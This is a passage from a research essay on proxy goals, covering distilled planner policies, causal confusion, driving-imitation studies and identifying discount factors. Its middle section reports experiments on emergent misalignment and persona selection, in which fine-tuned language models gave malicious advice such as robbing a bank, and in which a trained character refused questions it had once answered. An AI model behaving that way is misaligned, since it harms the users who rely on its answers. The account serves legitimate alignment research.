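where V is expected total reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax-regret training, an adversary (a second program) looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The adversary therefore supplies more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. In theory, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will also be within ε of the best reward on any mixture of the available levels.

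Actual adversaries are less thorough. One kind stores high-regret levels it finds, and another also edits stored levels to make new ones. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed about 10 per cent. The strongest combination, an editing adversary with access to the best achievable reward for every level, succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

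An adversary that doesn't know the best achievable reward in a level has to estimate it from the highest score the agent has obtained there. In the keys task, agents rarely got a high score on distinguishing levels by chance, so the estimate was poor, and the editing adversary did worse than random sampling. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some. The method also depends on the reward being correct in these unusual levels.

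The cart's engineers could try something similar by moving lamps in a simulator, letting the policy drive, and comparing its total cost with the planner's from the same starting point. A large gap would help them find buildings worth adding to the recordings. The planner is an imperfect baseline, since it looks only three steps ahead and can get stuck at a wet floor, but it is probably a better one than the policy's own best score.

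### Which feature the network picks

If training does not distinguish between two features, the network's own tendencies determine which one it follows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied these tendencies in 108 agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. To test whether each agent's choices were consistent, they fitted a score for each object using some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict the rest. The predictions of which object the agent chose more often were correct in 89.73 per cent of cases. The agents had trained on one goal object at a time, so the reward did not require their preferences among new pairs to be consistent.

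In these agents, shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze agent followed colour over shape. Both groups used networks designed for images. Which feature an agent prefers may therefore depend on details such as the particular shapes and colours, and engineers cannot predict it from a general rule about networks.

The proxy a policy acquires may still be predictable. Brown and Young built a simple model that simulates how ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, change over an agent's training history. After they fitted the model to agents with a single training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two goals in turn. They used only one network design, one kind of maze and one training run per agent, so it isn't clear how far the method extends. If it works more widely, engineers could estimate before training which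 proxy a policy is likely to acquire.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a failure of this type into a small language model. They first taught it to answer as one of two characters: "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob", who does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63 and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training had selected Alice for her behaviour on A, and her refusals on B came with it; the model had not lost the ability to answer. Since the researchers constructed both characters, the result shows that such a selection is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

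### From reward to distillation

All of these agents learned from reward, while a distilled policy learns from the planner's choices. The main difficulty is the same, because as long as the lamp and parcel stay together in the recordings, more labels do not help show which one is the goal. Other features of the planner, such as how far ahead it looks, can remain undetermined for the same reason.

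Reinforcement learning and distillation differ once training includes some states that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. The coin-collecting agent received one reward, 10 or 0, for a whole level, whereas a planner labels every state. If the lamp hangs in one corner and the parcel lies in another, the policy gets a separate correction at each recorded state where the routes to them diverge, and a single building can supply dozens of these states.

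Distillation also weakens one of the reasons for learning a proxy. The chest-opening agent learned to seek keys partly because it obtained them more often than it received reward. A distilled policy receives feedback at every step, whatever it responds to, so a proxy has no advantage from occurring more often. A proxy that is simpler to detect, as the lamp may be, still has that advantage.

These differences suggest that distillation might need a smaller share of distinguishing situations than reward training does. The figures of 1, 2 and 10 per cent cannot show whether it does, because they count whole levels and come from agents that explored for themselves. In distillation, the relevant share is the proportion of recorded states in which the two goals require different actions. That share was 1 per cent in the cart example, although the lamp and parcel were apart in 2 per cent. More labels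 help only if the recordings include such states. A planner that always starts from the same door may never visit the part of the building where the routes divide.

### The brake light

Research on imitation learning has found a related failure called causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks of identical design that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking well in the recordings, and the network given the full images learns to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only when the network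 itself brakes, so this network fails to brake and drives worse than the one with less information.

This car is a thought experiment. De Haan and colleagues tested policies on five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. They let some policies see the expert's previous action, which appeared in Pong as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action for several steps, so the previous action predicts the next one well. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they had a lower error than the others on recordings held back from training, but scored fewer points when they played.

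De Haan and colleagues also cite another group's results from a realistic driving game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far, 145 units against 269, and needed more than twice as many interventions, 2.94 against 1.30. It also collided more often, though the counts varied widely.

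The lamp appears with the parcel because of how people arranged the buildings, so the cart is safe until someone arranges a building differently. The brake light, by contrast, comes on because the expert brakes, so its link to braking changes as soon as the policy takes control, even on a familiar road. Held-out recordings cannot reveal this problem because the expert was driving in those too.

Causal confusion is usually a capability failure, since a car that fails to brake is not pursuing a different destination. It shows that training by imitation can reach a low loss by relying on the wrong feature, but not that the policy will steer competently towards that feature in the way that the coin-collecting agent steered to the right. The lamp case requires the policy both to rely on the wrong feature and to steer competently towards it.

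### What later work on imitation found

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to find out which inputs cause the expert's actions. They trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then compared subsets by letting the network act on them and totaling the rewards, or by asking the expert about states where the subsets led to the most different actions. On the two simplest tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to identify the right inputs. Asking the expert also helped there, with far fewer questions than the DAgger procedure needed, but it did not work on the video games.

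A planner is a convenient expert because engineers can rerun it in altered situations. The cart's engineers can move the lamp in a simulator, leave the parcel in place and run the planner again. Its choice will not change, because its cost function has no term for lamps, and recordings of both runs give the policy evidence that the lamp is irrelevant. But the engineers must first suspect that the policy might rely on the lamp, or vary enough of the surroundings that the lamp moves by chance.

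*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) named the "copycat problem", the common case where a policy repeats the previous action. Researchers have since tried several ways to discourage such shortcuts. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes hiding the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human demonstrators looked. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to identify misleading inputs, then masks them, without querying the expert again. Its experiments cover only two simple control tasks.

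Learned cost functions, like the one Byrnes suggested for LeCun's design, are open to the same confusion. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of reward functions that three robot systems learned from people's comparisons of pairs of movements. The learned rewards relied on misleading features even when people supplied many comparisons.

Hiding a misleading input may only make the policy rely on another one. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that learns from a planner with access to information the policy lacks. The planner labels every state the drone visits, which should leave the fewest states where a proxy goes uncorrected. The policy still learned a shortcut, copying the last velocity command. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied instead on the drone's measured velocity, which carries much the same information.

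## Proxy goals from missing information and earlier training

The drone's policy also had less information than the planner it copied. The same is true of any policy that works from camera images while its planner has exact positions. If the planner's choice depends on something the policy does not receive, the policy can copy that choice only by responding to something else that usually accompanies the missing information. The coffee robot, by contrast, could have learned to track the cup instead of the bowl, because both were in the picture.

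### Copying a planner that has more information

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the planner's behaviour and the policy's the imitation gap. They worked out what a perfectly trained policy does in this position. Let S be the full state and f(S) the part of it that the policy observes. If the policy can represent any rule based on its observations, the one with the lowest imitation loss is

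A(o) = E[π(S) | f(S) = o]

Here π(S) is the planner's probability distribution over actions in state S, and A(o) is the policy's distribution after observation o. The policy gives each action the planner's average probability for that action across the recorded states that look the same to the policy.

Suppose the cart comes to a T-junction and the parcel lies around the corner, on the left as often as on the right. The planner has the parcel's position and turns towards it. The policy's camera shows only the glow of a lamp, which is on the parcel's side in 90 per cent of the recordings. If q is the probability that the policy turns towards the glow, its average loss is

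L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it is about 0.325. A policy that ignores the glow and guesses has a loss of 0.693, so steering by the lamp lowers the imitation loss. With the parcel out of view, nothing in the image marks the exceptions, so the policy cannot get below 0.325 however many junctions the engineers record.

If the policy picks its turns at random with these probabilities, it goes the right way in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of cases. If it always takes the likelier turn, it is right in 90 per cent. In a new building where the glow matches the parcel's side only half the time, either version is right in 50 per cent of cases. The loss rises to about 1.204, well above the loss from guessing, because the policy still gives a probability of 0.9 to the turn the glow indicates, even though the glow no longer predicts the parcel's side.

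A cart pursuing the parcel would also follow the glow, since it is the best evidence available at the junction, so the wrong turn alone does not show that the policy has a proxy goal. The test comes a moment later, when the camera shows a lamp with no parcel under it. If the policy parks there, it is pursuing the lamp, but if it turns round, it was using the lamp as a clue. The recordings don't train the policy towards either behaviour, because the planner never enters the wrong corridor and so never shows how to leave it. The engineers could add the missing examples with DAgger, which would let the policy drive into the wrong corridor and record what the planner would do from there.

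A planner with full information also has no reason to explore. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) traces the imitation gap to exploration that the expert never demonstrates. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of a line, with a goal at one end. An agent that can see only the next square should walk to either end and turn back if the goal isn't there. The planner walks straight to the goal, which is on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the rest, so its imitator steps left or right at random until it happens to get near an end. This wandering serves no goal, so it is a capability failure.

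Another example from Weihs and colleagues shows how much reward an imitator can lose. One of four doors opens only with a code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the planner has information about which is which. The planner always opens the door that gives 2, so the imitator picks among the three at random and averages −2/3. An agent without the planner's information would do better to learn the code. In experiments on this task, pure imitation scored −0.59. Weihs and colleagues reached the full score of 1 with a method that imitates the planner only in states where the policy can reproduce the planner's choice, and learns from reward in the others.

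The imitation gap can look different when the policy outputs a number instead of probabilities. If the cart's steering runs from −1 to 1 and the loss is the squared difference from the planner's command, the best output at the junction is the average of the planner's commands, which is 0.8 towards the glow. With no lamp in view, the average is 0, and the cart drives straight into the wall between the two corridors.

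### Steering towards the next target point

Driving researchers have found both kinds of failure in networks that copy a planner. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) used a predictive controller in the driving simulator CARLA as their expert. The controller has the exact position of every road user, and it searches for a route, forecasts collisions and picks one of four target speeds. The networks that copy it receive camera images, laser scans and the next "target point", a map location in the middle of the lane. These points are about 30 metres apart on average.

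Small errors usually build up in a policy copied from fixed recordings, as they did on the simulated arm, but the best networks in CARLA completed most of their routes. To find out how, the researchers trained two versions of one network, TransFuser. One received target points and the other received commands such as "turn right at the next intersection". In towns where neither had trained, the version with target points completed 84 per cent of its routes and never strayed from them. The version with commands completed 56 per cent and left the route 0.86 times per kilometre.

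To find the reason, Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lane. The networks given target points steered for the nearest one, which returned them to the lane, while a version given commands got stuck on the pavement. The planner's path in the recordings always runs through the target points, so heading for the nearest one usually matches it. But when the next point lay far beyond a bend, the networks still headed straight for it, cutting the corner and driving into the opposing lane. TransFuser also produces a map of the road as a side task, and this map was quite accurate in the same scenes, so the network steered for the target point even though it had information about where the road went.

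Getting stuck on the pavement is a capability failure, but cutting the corner is closer to a proxy goal, because the car steers coherently towards a place that the planner only passes through while following the road. The same tendency had brought the car back to its lane, so this proxy improved performance in some unfamiliar situations and worsened it in others.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step in the network that averaged away the positions of things in the scene. Replacing it with one that kept positions raised route completion to 93 per cent and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from a shifted and rotated camera, so that the network learned to correct its own errors, cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. Their final system included further changes and more training data. Its driving score, which multiplies the percentage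 of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, was 70 in the unfamiliar towns, against 94 for the planner. Training in those towns as well raised the score to 90, so most of the gap came from unfamiliar surroundings.

They also found a harmless case of averaging. The planner drove at 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h, but the network drove at every speed in between. Approaching a green light that might turn red, it slowed to an intermediate speed. When a version of the network chose the single most likely speed instead, collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre.

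### A planner that is easier to copy

Nguyen and colleagues found in 2025 that the fix did not last, and that networks still fixated on target points even with a better internal representation of the scene. They looked for the cause in three differences between the planner and the policy. The planner reacts to road users that the policy's sensors cannot detect. It has exact speeds and accelerations, so it can pass others closely. It also follows a detailed route, including lane changes, while the policy receives only one point ahead.

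To reduce the first two differences, they restricted the planner. The new version ignores pedestrians outside the policy's view, brakes near visible hazards instead of relying on exact forecasts, and slows down at night and in heavy rain. It scored 73 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, exactly as the original planner had. But a network that copied the new version did much better than one that copied the original, as the first two rows show:

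| Setup (each row keeps the changes above it) | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the original planner | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Copying the restricted planner | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Combining the target point with the scene earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Giving the policy three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Two failures remained after the first change, even in clear weather with little traffic. If the target point was far away or in an odd position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the network's planned path broke into disconnected pieces. This is a capability failure, and the results in the third row come mainly from fixing it. If the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the network became "goal-fixated" and steered hard towards it, ignoring obstacles and traffic. The planner would not have done this in either case, so this fixation is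 the clearest proxy goal in the driving studies.

Missing information helps to explain the fixation on route points. A single point in the next lane does not indicate when to change lanes, so heading straight for it is the easiest rule that fits the recordings. The previous, current and next points together describe more of the manoeuvre. However, cars that were less drawn to the points left their routes more often, because they no longer steered sharply back after an error.

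A larger network with more data and sensors later reached 62 on Longest6 v2. The best version had a distance-adjusted score of 4.0 on much longer routes, averaging 12.4 kilometres, in a town it had never trained in, compared with 58.5 for the original planner. Training in that town raised the score to 14.7. These scores count all infractions, so they don't separate those caused by pursuing the wrong target from those caused by poor driving.

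### What a pretrained network already contains

The policies described so far learned their driving or delivery task mostly from the recordings. Engineers can also distil a planner into a network that has already learned from much other data. SimLingo, one of the competitors in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, is a vision-language-action model, a network that processes images and language and outputs actions, and it builds on the same original planner. Earlier training may have left several ways of behaving in such a network, and training on the recordings may strengthen one of them instead of creating a new one. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the researchers put the two ways of behaving into the network themselves. Experiments on large language models suggest that ordinary pretraining can also produce several ways of behaving.

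In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result and extended it to subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then trained separate copies of the model on each set.

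They tested the copies with 44 questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, slightly more on average when the errors were subtle. Training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. These answers are coherent and have nothing to do with cars, so a loss of ability does not explain them.

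A model can become misaligned without imitating wrong answers. The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so models trained to imitate them might have picked up the character behind the instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded wrong answers with a single number and gave it no text to copy. This model also became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". They concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

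They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into often interpretable components. They compared the components before and after the harmful training and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening one of them, the "toxic persona" component, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the copies that had undergone the harmful training.

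Later work supports the role of earlier training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment rates in open-weight models to as much as 62 per cent by strengthening single components. They searched a million web documents for text related to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity from before the narrow training to predict its alignment scores on particular questions.

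In Wang and colleagues' tests, natural human-written data produced broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also removed the misalignment from the insecure-code model by training it on 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how much such quick recoveries show. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and it did not return when they trained the model on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were matched, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and risky advice could misalign the model again. The experiments cover only one model, but they show that a superficial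 property of the data can strongly affect how far a behaviour spreads.

### The persona selection account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires modelling the people in it. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach the model, they ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person in general.

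A made-up calculation shows the logic. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious character would write insecure code half of the time, and a careful one once in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the probability of malice to

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both characters would comply equally often. The same answer leaves the probability at 1 per cent. As predicted, models trained on insecure code in experiments do not become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly request it. Researchers call adding such a request inoculation prompting. The result is good evidence for the account because the code the models learn to copy is the same and only the request changes.

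Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning purely as this kind of updating goes too far, and they are unsure how completely characters explain an assistant's behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines one of the other influences on how far a trait spreads, the relation between the character the training context brings out and the model's default character.

### From language models to planners

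These experiments all used language models and text that people or other models had written. They did not involve a planner, a cost function or a machine that moves, so they do not show that distilling a planner can have the same effect. At least four things would have to be true for the finding to transfer.

First, the policy would have to start from a network that already contains suitable characters or habits, since random parameters contain none for training to select. Marks and colleagues point out that programs that learned chess and Go entirely through self-play cannot have gotten their goals from characters in text.

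The network would also have to treat the planner's actions as evidence about those characters. This is plausible for chess moves, since the web has many annotated games, but less so for joint torques. Marks and colleagues expect assistants to rely on characters partly because developers train them to hold conversations, not to produce text that "decode[s] into motions of robotic arms". They suggest that their account might hold less well for assistants that run physical infrastructure or handle unfamiliar kinds of data. They also cite work in which small pretrained models seemed to learn new abilities from scratch when trained on hard chess puzzles.

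Even then, the network would acquire an unwanted character only if the planner's choices fit that character better than a harmless one. The language models turned malicious after training on bad answers but not after training on correct ones. A well-designed planner's choices could still have this effect, because good choices can look bad to an observer with less information. A driving planner that has a cyclist's exact speed can safely pass very close, as Nguyen and colleagues' original planner did with other road users. People who drive that way are usually reckless. A network that had learned about drivers from text and video might therefore become more reckless in general, even though every recorded manoeuvre was safe for the planner. This conjecture combines the two sources of unintended goals, but no driving study described here has tested it.

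Finally, the selected character would have to affect the policy's actions. The experiments mostly measured answers to questions, but a robot's network could give hostile answers without any change in its motor commands.

Engineers could test the idea by distilling the same recordings into two networks of the same design, one pretrained and one not, and comparing them in situations unlike those in the recordings. The pretrained network would probably be more capable overall, so a difference in scores would prove little. The test would be more informative if the pretrained network competently did something that neither the planner nor the other network does, such as passing close to pedestrians when there was plenty of room.

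## What a policy's choices can show about its time horizon

The cart's three-step planner takes the shorter corridor at the junction even when water blocks that corridor four steps ahead, and a good copy of the planner does the same. The copy may give no weight to anything four steps away, or it may look much further ahead but penalize water less than the planner does. A single choice can't show which explanation is right, and economists have shown that even a complete record of choices may not.

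### The discount factor in economics

The result concerns dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to study decisions such as when to replace an engine or whether to take a job. In each period, a person observes the current state, picks one of several options, receives utility (economists' term for reward) and moves to a new state. Economists assume that people maximise their total expected utility, discounted by a factor γ. Each option's utility also has a random part that the researcher can't see, so the models predict the probability of each choice.

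Data identify a quantity if only one value fits them. John Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how much remains undetermined in dynamic discrete choice models. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate the result that, for any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, some set of utilities reproduces every choice probability exactly. That set is unique once the researcher fixes the utility of a reference option, usually at zero.

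The result already assumes that the researcher knows the exact probability of every choice in every state, and where each choice leads, so more data would not help. Many researchers assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often has no economic justification, since estimates of people's discount factors vary widely between populations and kinds of choice.

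### One policy with two discount factors

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a matching result for policies that choose with some randomness. Their agents receive the ordinary reward plus a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices. With this bonus, the best policy gives every action a nonzero probability. The formulas here give the bonus a weight of 1.

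Let V(s) be the total discounted reward, including bonuses, that the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. The best policy π then satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. An action is probable if its immediate reward and the discounted value of where it leads add up to a lot. Rearranging gives the reward:

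r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Cao and colleagues show that one can use this formula starting from the policy alone. For any policy that gives every action some probability, any γ from 0 to just below 1, and any function V, the formula produces a reward for which the policy is optimal and V is the true value function. The policy leaves so much open because it contains fewer independent numbers than the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one value for each state.

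Suppose an agent in state A stays there with probability 0.731 and goes to state B, which it can never leave, with probability 0.269. If γ = 0 and V(A) = 0, the rewards are the logarithms of the two probabilities, −0.31 for staying and −1.31 for going. This agent usually stays because staying has the higher reward.

Now let γ = 0.9, V(A) = 0 and V(B) = −10. The reward for staying is still −0.31, but the reward for going is −1.31 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.69. Despite this large reward for going, the agent usually stays, because it would receive a reward of −1 at every step in B for ever. Those future rewards are worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 on arrival, or −9 when the agent is still in A. The total value of going is therefore 7.69 − 9 = −1.31, the same as for the short-sighted agent, so the two agents have the same policy.

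The difference appears if someone rebuilds the surroundings so that going leads straight back to A, and both agents know it:

| | Short-sighted agent (γ = 0) | Far-sighted agent (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Reward for going | −1.31 | 7.69 |
| Probability of going when it leads to B | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Probability of going when it leads back to A | 26.9% | 99.97% |

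Both options now have the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. For the far-sighted agent, the value of going is 8 higher than that of the alternative, so the odds that it goes are e⁸ to 1, or about 3,000 to 1.

Fixing the reward of a reference option, as economists do, would not have identified the agent's time horizon in the original surroundings. If staying in A and being in B both have a reward of 0, the agent's choices imply a reward for going of −1.00 with γ = 0 and 1.82 with γ = 0.9. The short-sighted agent dislikes going, while the far-sighted one likes it but loses little by waiting, since it can still go later.

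Many methods in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, treat an action's probability as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes the agent is myopic. An engineer who applied such a method to the cart's policy would find a short-sighted explanation because the method allows no other kind.

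### When the best next step is also the best in the long run

The formula is closely related to potential-based shaping, a technique that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It gives every state a number Φ(s), called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. They proved that this never changes which policies are best in the long run, in any environment. Along any endless path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

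[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

In the formula for the reward, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] is a shaping term with potential Φ = −V. Every reward that explains the policy is therefore log π(a|s) plus shaping. If log π(a|s) is the whole reward, every state has a value of zero, so an agent that looks ahead chooses exactly as a short-sighted agent would.

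Shaping can also make a short-sighted planner act like a far-sighted one. Suppose the cart's engineers know J(s), the lowest total cost still to come from each state s. They can then set the shaped cost of each move to the cost of the next state, plus J at the next state, minus J at the current state. At the junction, J is 21, the total cost of the longer, dry corridor. The first step into the shorter corridor costs 5 and leaves 20 to come, so its shaped cost is 5 + 20 − 21 = 4. The first step into the longer corridor costs 6 and leaves 15, so its shaped cost is 6 + 15 − 21 = 0. A planner that looks only one step ahead therefore takes the dry corridor.

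In general, the shaped cost of a move is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible choice, so a one-step planner with this cost and a planner with an unlimited horizon and the original cost agree in every state, apart from ties. If engineers distilled both, they could not tell from the recordings which planner had produced them. The planners would choose differently only after a change in the surroundings, such as someone mopping up the water, because J would then be out of date, like a critic that hasn't been retrained.

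### Changing what happens later

The two-state example suggests a test of whether a policy's choice changes when an action's later consequences change but its immediate ones stay the same. Such tests assume that immediate utility is the same in two situations, so any difference in choices must come from later consequences. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction, and Abbring and Daljord analyse it.

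One example is a study of drug insurance under Medicare, the US health programme for older people. Patients paid 25 per cent of additional costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and 100 per cent from there to $5,726. A short-sighted patient would change their spending only when the higher rate began. A patient who looked ahead and was close to the threshold late in the year would cut back before reaching it, even though they would still pay only 25 per cent of the price of the next prescription. In another example, drivers bought petrol more often as they came closer to earning a reward from a loyalty scheme. If the points they already had didn't affect how much they enjoyed the next purchase, buying more often is evidence that they valued the future reward.

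Engineers can test the cart in the same way by presenting the junction twice, with the fourth spot in the shorter corridor wet the first time and dry the second. The costs of the first three steps are the same in both cases, so a three-step planner takes the shorter corridor both times. A planner with an unlimited horizon takes it when it is dry (15 against 21) and avoids it when it is wet (25 against 21). If the policy's choice changes with the water, something beyond the third step affects that choice.

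Such a response shows that the agent gives some weight to later consequences, but not how far ahead it looks. The far-sighted agent in the two-state example could have γ = 0.3 and V(B) = −30 instead of γ = 0.9 and V(B) = −10. Since γV(B) would still be −9, the reward for going would still be 7.69, and the agent would respond the same way when going leads back to A. It would care less about the future but dislike B more, losing 21 at every step there instead of 1.

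Abbring and Daljord remove some of this freedom by fixing the utility of the reference option. They then derive an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. In simplified notation, it is

response = γ(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

The response is how much the log odds of choosing one option over another differ between the two situations. D₀ measures how the change of situation shifts what the person can expect one step ahead, D₁ measures the shift two steps ahead, and so on. Researchers can calculate all the D terms from the choices and their results.

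The equation can have more than one solution. In an example with three states, the response is 0.04, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. D₀ is 0.129, and all the later terms are slightly negative. At 0.34, the later terms hardly count, and the response is small because D₀ is multiplied by a low discount factor. At 0.95, the later terms add up and cancel about two thirds of D₀. The same behavior can therefore come from a person who cares little about a large change in prospects or from one who cares a lot about a small change.

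Some decisions do have a single solution for the discount factor. In Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, who managed the maintenance of a fleet of buses, a new engine reset a bus's mileage to zero. The future after a replacement was therefore the same whatever the old mileage had been. This makes all the terms after D₀ vanish, so at most one discount factor fits. The result requires two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, an assumption that Abbring and Daljord consider questionable for Zurcher's buses.

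A known final period also helps, because choices in that period depend only on immediate utility. If utilities stay the same over time, researchers can learn them from the last period and use the period before it to find the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that comparing the last two periods leaves at most one solution if the choices differ or the change shifts what people can expect. In the two-state example, the far-sighted agent goes almost every time on the last step and about 55 per cent of the time on the step before, while the short-sighted agent goes 27 per cent of the time on both.

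The cart's recordings don't contain this kind of evidence. Its planner uses a receding horizon that always extends three steps ahead, so the cart's choices do not change as time passes. To use the method, engineers would need trials that end and a policy that receives the time remaining as an input and has learned what that input means.

### When a missing response shows short-sightedness

An agent with γ = 0 never responds to a change that affects only the future. Other agents may also fail to respond, because near and distant effects can cancel. Suppose a change improves the agent's prospects by 1 at the next step and worsens them by 2 at the step after. The predicted response is γ(1 − 2γ), which is zero for γ = 0 and also for γ = 0.5. Abbring and Daljord rule this out by requiring that the sum of the D terms not be zero at any positive discount factor. The simplest way to meet this requirement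 is to choose a change that shifts prospects in the same direction at every later step it affects. Water in the fourth spot does this, since it only adds cost.

The change also has to matter to the agent. Abbring and Daljord describe firms that decide each year whether to serve a market. If entering and leaving are free, a firm can ignore the future and maximise this year's profit, so its choices reveal nothing about its discount factor. Similarly, a cart policy that avoids cones will not respond to water, however far ahead it looks, unless the engineers also put out cones.

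The economists' models assume that people know how their options affect the future, but a distilled policy may lack that information. It may be unable to see the fourth spot, or it may never have learned what water does. As a control, the engineers can wet the second spot of the shorter corridor instead. The three-step planner then avoids that corridor, because turning back before the water costs 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 and the longer corridor costs 15. A policy that responds to water in the second spot but not in the fourth can evidently detect water and tends to avoid it. Its lack of response to the fourth spot is then good evidence of a short horizon, as long as its camera shows both spots equally clearly.

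### The same cost with a longer horizon

The discussion so far has allowed the policy's reward to be almost anything. If the policy has acquired the planner's own cost, it is easier to find out whether it counts that cost over 3 steps or over 30, because the engineers can run a planner with each horizon and compare their actions with the policy's. But only states where the two planners act differently can distinguish the horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which infers the horizons of several experts, explicitly assumes that each pair of experts acts differently in at least one state.

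The 3-step and 30-step planners may rarely disagree. Suppose they disagree in 2 per cent of the recorded states, and the policy fails to match the 3-step planner in 3 per cent. A policy that always acted as the 30-step planner does would fail to match the 3-step planner in only 2 per cent, so the overall error rate cannot show which horizon the policy follows.

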